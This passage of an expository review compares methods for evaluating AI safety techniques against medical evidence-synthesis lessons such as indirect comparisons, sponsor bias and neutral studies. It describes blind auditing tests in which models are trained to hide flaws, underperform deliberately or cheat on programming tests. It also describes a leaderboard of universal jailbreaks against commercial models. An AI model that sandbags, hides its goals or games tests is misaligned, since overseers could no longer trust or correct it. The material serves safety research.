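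Direct and indirect evidence can conflict for reasons that reviewers cannot identify. Dias and Caldwell describe a network of trials of drugs for delaying premature labour. In trials that compared magnesium sulfate directly with a placebo or no treatment, pregnancies lasted about 0.1 weeks less with the drug. The network estimate, which also used indirect evidence, was that they lasted 1.3 weeks longer with the drug. Statistical tests found some evidence of conflict, but the reviewers could not explain it and could only take it into account in their decisions.

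Network analyses often end in a ranking that is easy to overinterpret. In the same network, prostaglandin inhibitors had a 74% probability of being the best treatment. Such probabilities are very sensitive to uncertainty in the underlying effects, and a treatment can rank above another without good evidence that it works better. A ranking of safety techniques drawn from separate papers should at least include the estimated effects and their intervals.

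### How often direct and indirect results disagree in medicine

Bucher and colleagues tried their method on two drug regimens that prevent a form of pneumonia in people with HIV. The indirect comparison gave an odds ratio of 0.37 in favour of one regimen, while trials that compared the two directly gave a risk ratio (a ratio of failure rates) of 0.64 in favour of the same one. The indirect estimate made the advantage look much larger, though some of the gap may come from the scales, because an odds ratio lies further from 1 than the risk ratio for the same data. The difference between the two estimates was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.11). Bucher and colleagues recommend that researchers seek direct comparisons and treat indirect ones as limited evidence.

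Song and colleagues repeated this check on 112 sets of trials in which reviewers could compare two treatments both directly and through a third. The sets covered 1,552 trials and 478,775 patients. The two results differed significantly in 16 sets (14%), while chance alone would produce about 5%. An earlier, smaller study had found 3 cases in 44.

Fourteen percent may understate the problem, because many of the sets were too small to reveal a real disagreement. Of the 39 direct comparisons that found a significant difference, only 13 had an indirect comparison that found the same. One indirect comparison found a significant difference in the opposite direction. When Song and colleagues combined the two kinds of evidence, 14 of the 39 significant results stopped being significant, while only 3 of the other 73 became significant.

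However, across 65 sets that compared a newer or more intensive treatment with an older or milder one, the indirect method did not significantly over- or underestimate the newer or more intensive treatment on average. This is reassuring about the method overall, but the direction of the error in any single comparison is still unknown.

Whole networks give similar figures. *Evaluation of inconsistency in networks of interventions* (Veroniki, Vasiliadis and colleagues, 2013) examined 40 published networks containing 303 closed loops. About one in eight of the networks were inconsistent, as were between 2% and 9% of the loops, depending on the statistical method. The choice of effect scale hardly changed the share of inconsistent loops. This weakens the case for odds ratios a little, although the choice can still matter a great deal in a particular comparison, as it did for A and B.

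Both studies found more inconsistency under conditions that are normal in AI safety. Veroniki and colleagues found more in loops where a single study supplied one of the comparisons, and most new safety techniques have been tested in only one study. Song and colleagues found more when there were few trials and when the outcome was subjective, such as how a patient feels. Whether a response is harmful is also subjective.

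Checklists don't seem to be enough for reviewers to judge in advance which indirect comparisons to trust. Xiong, Parekh-Bhurke and colleagues (2013) scored sets of trials for how alike they were in *Overall similarity and consistency assessment scores are not sufficiently accurate*, and the scores did not predict well when direct and indirect estimates would disagree.

### What models, attacks and judges do to an indirect comparison

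Nobody appears to have published a *meta-analysis* of AI safety techniques, meaning a study that statistically pools earlier results. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a systematic review of how safety evaluations of language models fail, covers work from January 2018 to June 2026. It does not give a pooled estimate, citing differences in the studies' benchmarks, judges and assumptions about attackers. The closest attempt in a neighbouring field is *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025). Its studies differed substantially, and leaving out one noticeably shifted the pooled result.

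How well a technique works depends on the **model** it is applied to. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) tested four methods of reducing social bias on ten language models and found that the effects varied significantly between types of model. Some methods also damaged general language ability, but less so in larger models. Circuit breaking made one family of models refuse fewer plain harmful requests and another family refuse more, so an indirect comparison could rank it above or below a rival depending on which family its inventors had used.

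**Attacks** are effect modifiers as well. Luo and Han found that no jailbreak defence wins everywhere, as did earlier comparisons, including one with 19 attacks and 9 defences and another with 9 of each. When one defence wins against some attacks and loses against others, the ranking depends on the mix of attacks, as in the invented example with 70% and 30% jailbreaks.

An indirect comparison can also be wrong when studies allow different numbers of attempts per request, even if each study measures its untreated model in exactly the same way as its treated one. Suppose a technique halves the chance that a single attempt succeeds, from 10% to 5%. With one attempt per request, the ratio of the success rates is 0.50 and the odds ratio is 0.47. With 25 independent attempts, and a request counting as broken if any attempt works, the success rates become 93% (1 − 0.9²⁵) and 72% (1 − 0.95²⁵). The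 ratio of the rates rises to 0.78, which makes the technique look weaker, but the odds ratio falls to 0.20, which makes it look stronger.

Chouldechova and colleagues liken this kind of mismatch to comparing one treatment's two-year survival with another's three-year survival. Medicine handles unequal follow-up with the *hazard ratio*, which compares the risk per unit of time. Roever and Biondi-Zoccai (2016), in *Network Meta-analysis to Synthesize Evidence for Decision Making in Cardiovascular Research*, prefer it to the other two ratios when trials last for different periods. The equivalent here is the logarithm of the share of requests that survived every attempt with the technique, divided by the logarithm of that share without it. The result is 0.49 for both one attempt and 25. This correction is partial at best, because it assumes that all requests are equally hard to break and that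 attempts are independent, which is rarely true when attackers learn from each refusal.

Judges introduce errors that the shared comparator doesn't remove. Suppose B's study has an accurate judge, while A's judge marks every unsafe response correctly but also marks 10% of safe ones as unsafe. If A truly cuts the failure rate from 60% to 20%, its study will show a fall from 64% to 28%. The ratio of failure rates rises from 0.33 to 0.44, so A looks worse than B, although their true ratios are equal. This judge is equally strict with A and the comparator, but a judge that is stricter with some methods than with others can distort the results more. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that the same attack method could rank first or last depending on the judge, and that changing the number of attempts could reverse a ranking.

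AI researchers can save every response and have a single judge score the outputs of both studies later, whereas doctors can't re-examine the patients of a finished trial. They can also divide the saved results by type of attack, which would have exposed the mismatch between the 70% and 30% tests. Both methods require the original researchers to publish individual responses, not just averages.

### What each kind of study contributes

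A study that tests rival techniques together estimates the difference between them directly, with much less noise than an indirect comparison based on the same number of runs. It also provides the only internal check on indirect comparisons, because its result can be compared with the indirect estimate for the same techniques. If it shows that A and B differ by about as much as their separate papers implied, the indirect estimates that link other techniques through those papers become a little more believable.

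A shared baseline can also connect techniques that would otherwise have no link. For one outcome in the premature-labour network, no chain of trials joined two of the nine treatment categories, one of them alcohol, to the rest, so no calculation could compare them. Two safety papers that use different models, private attack sets and their own judges are nearly in that position. Both include an untreated model, but because the models and measurements differ, subtracting each paper's baseline result gives little basis for comparing the techniques.

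Studies that each test only one technique can still be used to compare techniques if they share a baseline. If ten teams each tested a different technique against the same untreated model, with the same cases and the same judge, their results would give an estimate for each of the 45 pairs of techniques. This is why medical reviewers keep placebo trials in a network even when no doctor would prescribe a placebo. Li, Puhan and colleagues (2011), in *Network meta-analysis*, describe two reviews of newer antidepressants that reached conflicting conclusions, partly because one had left out the placebo trials.

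Selective publication can bias those studies. Li and colleagues suggest that selective reporting may affect placebo trials more than trials between active drugs, which would distort any network built on them. In AI safety, a team that tries many variants of a technique and publishes the best one exaggerates its effect over the untreated model. Subtracting one team's exaggerated effect from another's removes the error only if both teams exaggerated by the same amount.

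A team that lacks the resources to run rival methods can still make its study easy to link to others. The most useful steps are to include a publicly available model, attack set and judge alongside its own, to report the counts for the untreated model, and to add one easy-to-run comparator that other teams also use, such as a fixed safety prompt. Jansen and Naci advise reviewers to list the likely effect modifiers before comparing results between studies, using prior knowledge or subgroup results within single studies. Inferring them from the differences between trials can lead to false conclusions about why the trials disagree. For a jailbreak defence, the list would probably start with the model, its earlier safety training, the type of attack, the number of attempts and the judge.

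An indirect comparison can then help a developer decide which rivals to run. If A's 20% failure rate on its own model is accurate and the odds ratio carries over from B's model, the interval of 0.32 to 1.31 implies that B's failure rate on A's model would be between about 16% and 44%. B could be at most about 4 points better than A, so a developer who doesn't care about 4 points can skip B. Otherwise, the developer can run both techniques on the same 200 cases, which is usually not feasible in medicine but often takes very little computing for a language model.

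## Use independent comparisons and blind tests

Running two techniques on the same cases avoids the guesswork of an indirect comparison, but someone still has to choose the cases, the settings and the scoring method. If that person invented one of the techniques, their choices can unintentionally favour it. Drug companies often pay for trials that compare their own products with a competitor's, so there is good medical data on how large this bias can be.

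### When the maker pays for the trial

*Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres, Davis and colleagues, 2006) examined 42 reports of trials that compared newer schizophrenia drugs with each other. Drug companies had helped to fund 33 of them. The researchers took 30 abstracts from these trials, replaced the drug names with "Drug A" and "Drug B", hid the doses, and asked two doctors which drug each abstract favoured. The doctors never disagreed about the winner, and they picked the sponsor's drug in 27 of the 30 abstracts (90%). Trials of the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions depending on which maker had paid for them.

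The researchers then read the full reports for choices that could have helped the sponsor, and some of the clearest cases involved doses. Studies in the mid-1990s suggested that risperidone works best at 4 to 8 mg a day and that higher doses add side effects but no benefit. Its maker ran trials at 2 to 6 mg, while some competitors' trials allowed up to 12 mg. Trials against olanzapine often limited the drug to 15 mg, although 20 mg is the most effective dose. The table lists these and other choices, with an equivalent for safety techniques in the last column.

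| Choice | In the drug trials | In a test of safety techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the rival | Too much risperidone, too little olanzapine | A poor threshold or untuned settings for the rival |
| Time allowed | A short trial, when the rival drug needs a slow build-up | Ending the rival's training too early |
| Cases | Patients whom the rival drug may already have failed | Attacks collected because they got past the rival filter |
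| Margin | "Equivalent" at just over 60% of the rival's effect | A margin that almost any cheap monitor would meet |
| Reporting | Bad results in one late sentence, or nowhere | The best of several benchmarks in the abstract |

Researchers have the same freedom with *endpoints*, the outcomes that a trial measures. The letter *Comparing Antipsychotic Efficacy* describes a trial, paid for by olanzapine's maker, in which olanzapine and risperidone did not differ on 21 of 25 measures of efficacy. The study's abstract still stressed olanzapine's advantage.

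Heres and colleagues call their analysis speculative, because only repeating each trial without the suspect choice could show that the choice changed the result. They found most of the problems subtle and did not think the companies had set out to mislead. Company trials were also often better run than the others. The nine trials without company money had between 9 and 113 patients per group, and many such trials are too small to find a difference. Their proposed remedy for doses therefore keeps the companies involved. The company running a trial would ask the competitor to suggest the dose of its own drug, or consult an outside expert and name that person in the report.

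*Head-to-head randomized trials are mostly industry sponsored* (Flacco, Manzoli and colleagues, 2015), a larger survey covering many diseases, examined 319 head-to-head trials published in 2011, each with at least 100 participants. The 182 trials funded by companies included 82% of all participants. A result counted as favourable if the experimental treatment did better on at least one main outcome, or proved no worse in a trial designed to show that. Results were favourable in 83% of company-funded trials and 59% of trials with only nonprofit funding. Of the 57 company-funded trials designed to show non-inferiority or equivalence, 55 succeeded.

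The gap may have innocent causes, such as companies running better trials or paying only for trials of drugs that already look promising. Companies may also choose weak comparators and convenient outcomes, or leave failures unpublished. Flacco and colleagues could not tell how much each contributes. Picking promising drugs can't explain the contradictory antipsychotic trials, in which each company's drug beat the other's, unless the two trials enrolled very different patients. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* (Bero, Oostvogel and colleagues, 2007) found a similar pattern for statins. Even among industry-funded trials, the sponsor's identity was the main factor associated with the result.

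*The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies* (2022), however, found no significant gap among trials with an active comparator, where 85% of industry-funded trials and 71% of the rest had positive results. Across all trials, the figures were 85% and 67%. But only 37 trials in the whole sample had no industry funding, so the survey could easily have missed a real difference in the smaller active-comparator group.

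### Neutral comparison studies

The inventor of a computational method usually writes the first paper that compares it with others. *Experiments in Computing*, a survey of how computer scientists use experiments, argues that researchers should not be able to choose the rival system, the data, the settings or the criteria to suit their own system. It adds that such experiments often lack the usual precautions against experimenter bias, such as blinding.

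In *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences*, Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster (2013) cited the parallel with clinical research and called for more comparisons by people with no stake in the outcome. They complained that many journals give such studies little consideration, although readers value them. *Sustained software development, not number of citations or journal choice* restates their three criteria for a *neutral comparison study*. The article's main purpose is to compare methods rather than introduce one, the researchers generally had no part in developing the methods, and the test data and scoring are sensible. AxBench fails the second criterion because its authors also entered a method.

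Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2021), in *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods*, measured how much an inventor's involvement affects comparisons between methods. They studied a narrow field with many competing methods, the cleaning of raw data from a chip that measures chemical marks at about 450,000 places on human DNA. They found 19 pairs of methods that had been compared at least twice, once in the paper that introduced the newer method and again in a later paper by people who had developed neither.

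In the papers that introduced them, the newer methods won 18 of 19 comparisons (95%) with older methods. Later neutral papers compared the same pairs 77 times, and the newer methods won 64%, with ties counted as half a win. Because the pairs were the same, a different selection of methods can't explain the drop. Newer methods that were no better than the older ones would win about half the time, so the 64% rate suggests that the field made real progress, but much less than the introducing papers implied.

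Even an honest inventor may look for a bug when the new method gets a bad result, but accept the same result for a rival without checking. The inventor may also report the luckiest of several variants or test mainly on familiar kinds of data. Buchka and colleagues acknowledge that the person who extracted the results for their study knew which papers had introduced the methods, and that their count ignores how large each win was. They also could not calculate confidence intervals, because many of the comparisons overlap.

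Their definition of neutrality is useful when independent studies are scarce. A paper that introduces a method C and compares it with A and B is biased about C, but it has no obvious reason to favour A over B. The AlphaAlign paper, for instance, contains a neutral comparison of circuit breaking with plain refusal training, since both appear there only as rivals. C's inventors may, however, have taken little care with A or B. An evaluator can reduce that risk by using the remedy from medicine, which is to send each rival's inventors the planned settings before the final runs.

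### Blind tests with a planted flaw

Wishful thinking is especially likely when testing auditing tools, because someone who knows what is wrong with a model will find hints of it almost anywhere. In a *blind auditing test*, one group plants a flaw in a model and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is.

People played the first such games. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of four human teams found the hidden aim in one model, which had learned to exploit errors in the system that scored its training. In another game, teams looked for models that deliberately underperformed on tests, and could not identify them through ordinary conversation alone. These games need skilled people, who can't play the same game twice because they already know the answer. An AI agent can, because it keeps no memory of earlier attempts. AuditBench therefore used an agent running on Claude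 Haiku 4.5, which investigated each model organism 16 times with each tool.

Half of the organisms learned their flaw from 40,000 invented documents that described the behaviour, and half from example conversations that displayed it. In each half, some models learned to hide the flaw only by imitating answers that did not reveal it, and others also learned from their own confessions as examples of what not to say.

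The choice of organism affected the results as much as the choice of tool. Nearly all of the best tool's lead over ordinary chat came from the models trained on documents, where the agent found the flaw in 83% to 87% of audits. On the hardest group, trained on conversations and on their own confessions, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and 9 of the 12 tools did worse. An evaluator who had built only document-trained models would have been far too confident in recommending the best tool.

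#### From a good tool to a good investigation

Sheshadri and colleagues also scored the tools without running a full investigation. In one test, a judge that already knew the hidden behaviour read the tool's outputs and marked those that revealed it or pointed to the right area. In the other, a model read all the outputs at once and made ten guesses, without asking the suspect model anything. Tools that did well on these tests often failed to help the agent.

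Sometimes the agent didn't use the tool. One tool lets the agent give the model raw text to continue, outside the usual chat format, and the agent never used it in two thirds of the runs that offered it. The version with a helper model, which performed best, leaves the agent less to work out for itself. In other cases the tool distracted the agent. Petri supplied summaries of its own conversations with the model, and agents that read them questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone. They found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but the animal-welfare behaviour in only 37 of 64, down from 60. Overall, Petri lowered the success rate from 35.5% to 30.9%.

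The most common difficulty for a blind investigator may be thinking of the right hypothesis. For example, one model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder highlighted features about competitive programming, and a judge who knew the flaw would see the connection at once. The blind investigator agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. The full blind test is therefore worth running, even though the short tests take far fewer resources and are useful while a tool is under development.

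Several of the researchers had also helped to build Petri, which scored below chat, so their interest in it evidently didn't decide the result. However, they also built the helper-model versions that scored highest, and they tuned their tools on 12 of the organisms. The reported results include at least some of those 12, such as the model that opposes AI regulation. Agents found that behavior in 1 of 16 runs with chat and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. A cleaner test would report results for the organisms used for tuning separately.

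Every model in AuditBench has a planted flaw, and the investigator agent knows it is looking for one. The success rates therefore don't show how often the agent would accuse a model that has no planted flaw. Adding some of these models, without telling the agent which they are, would test this. The main results also come from a single Llama model, and the tools may perform differently on others.

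### Outside tests of finished products

In July 2026, the nonprofit research organisation FAR.AI published *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of commercial AI products. The team attacked the leading models of four companies through their public interfaces, using the same attacks and scoring for each. The test set had 360 harmful requests, divided evenly between chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. The team assembled 1,500 jailbreaks from publicly known techniques, 1,000 at random and 500 chosen by an experienced attacker. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area.

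| Product | Universal jailbreaks, random (of 1,000) | Universal jailbreaks, expert (of 500) | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The team screened Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with a lower reasoning setting than the other two models. These two did best even though a lower setting would normally make a model easier to jailbreak. To check the automated scoring, team members labelled 600 attempts by hand. The scoring wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attempts as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes, so the true numbers are probably higher than those in the table. The miss rate was similar for Gemini and an earlier Grok, so it shouldn't change the order of Gemini and Grok.

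The leaderboard ranks whole products, so it can't isolate the effect of any single technique. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, describes safeguards as refusal training, filters on requests and answers, and monitors that read a model's reasoning. Outsiders see only the final output. The expert's jailbreaks included 10 that were universal for biological requests against Grok 4.3 and none against Grok 4.5, but the newer model did no better in the other areas. Nobody outside the company can tell from these tests whether a filter, the training or the model made the difference. Timm and colleagues sensibly recommend independent filters and monitoring of a model's reasoning, but the leaderboard can't show how much either one contributes.

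Testers can also be only partly independent. According to *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, FAR.AI had earlier worked with OpenAI to test GPT-5 and improve its safeguards, and a later OpenAI model was one of the two that did best. The shared attacks and hand-checked scoring make deliberate favouritism unlikely, and Claude did equally well. But a tester who has helped strengthen a product against certain attacks may later test it with similar ones.

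### Where these designs run out

The work required limits both designs. AuditBench needed 11,648 investigations, with 16 runs for each pairing of its 56 models and 13 set-ups. The researchers also had to retrain some models and repeat the experiments after finding that a fault in part of the training data made those models invent messages from the user. Running all 1,500 jailbreaks on all 360 requests against four products would have taken 2.16 million conversations, so Timm and colleagues tried each jailbreak on a few requests and kept only those that worked. This avoids most of that work, but a short screening can discard a jailbreak that would have passed the full test.

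**Saturation** makes the best products impossible to rank. The team also found no universal jailbreaks in Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, so four products tied at zero. By the method the team uses for its confidence intervals, a product with none in 1,000 random attempts could still be vulnerable to up to about 0.4% of such jailbreaks. There are over 100 million possible combinations, so that would be about 400,000 jailbreaks, and two products with zeros could differ greatly. Attacks that adapt to a product's answers would probably separate the tied products, but the team left them out because they cost too much to run at this scale.

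Once a test is public, developers can tune to it. Timm and colleagues write that companies already block widely shared jailbreaks, so copying one word for word tends to fail. A company could likewise block the published combinations and score well without being much safer. FAR.AI withholds some of its attacks, which helps as long as they stay private. Blind tests are more fragile because seeing the answers even once invalidates them. AuditBench's models and their flaws are now public, so anyone who develops a tool on them is no longer blind, and neither is a future AI investigator that read about them in training. A tool needs a final test on new models whose flaws its developers have never seen.

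Lack of access is the biggest obstacle for outsiders. Many of the tools in AuditBench read or change a model's internal activity, which was possible because Llama is an open model. Companies keep the internals of their strongest models private. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines the outside auditing of leading AI companies as work that depends on "deep, secure access to non-public information". With such access, an outside team could test one filter by running the same model with the filter on and off, which the public interface does not allow.

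Two rival techniques could be tested in the same way. Each inventor would set up their own method, and a third party would hold the test cases, run both methods and score the answers without knowing which method produced them. Everyone would agree beforehand to publish the result. Such arrangements are rare in medicine. Flacco and colleagues examined 319 trials and found only three in which two companies jointly paid for a direct test of one's drug against the other's. A test of two AI techniques costs far less than a drug trial, but both inventors must still accept that the published result might favor the other's method.
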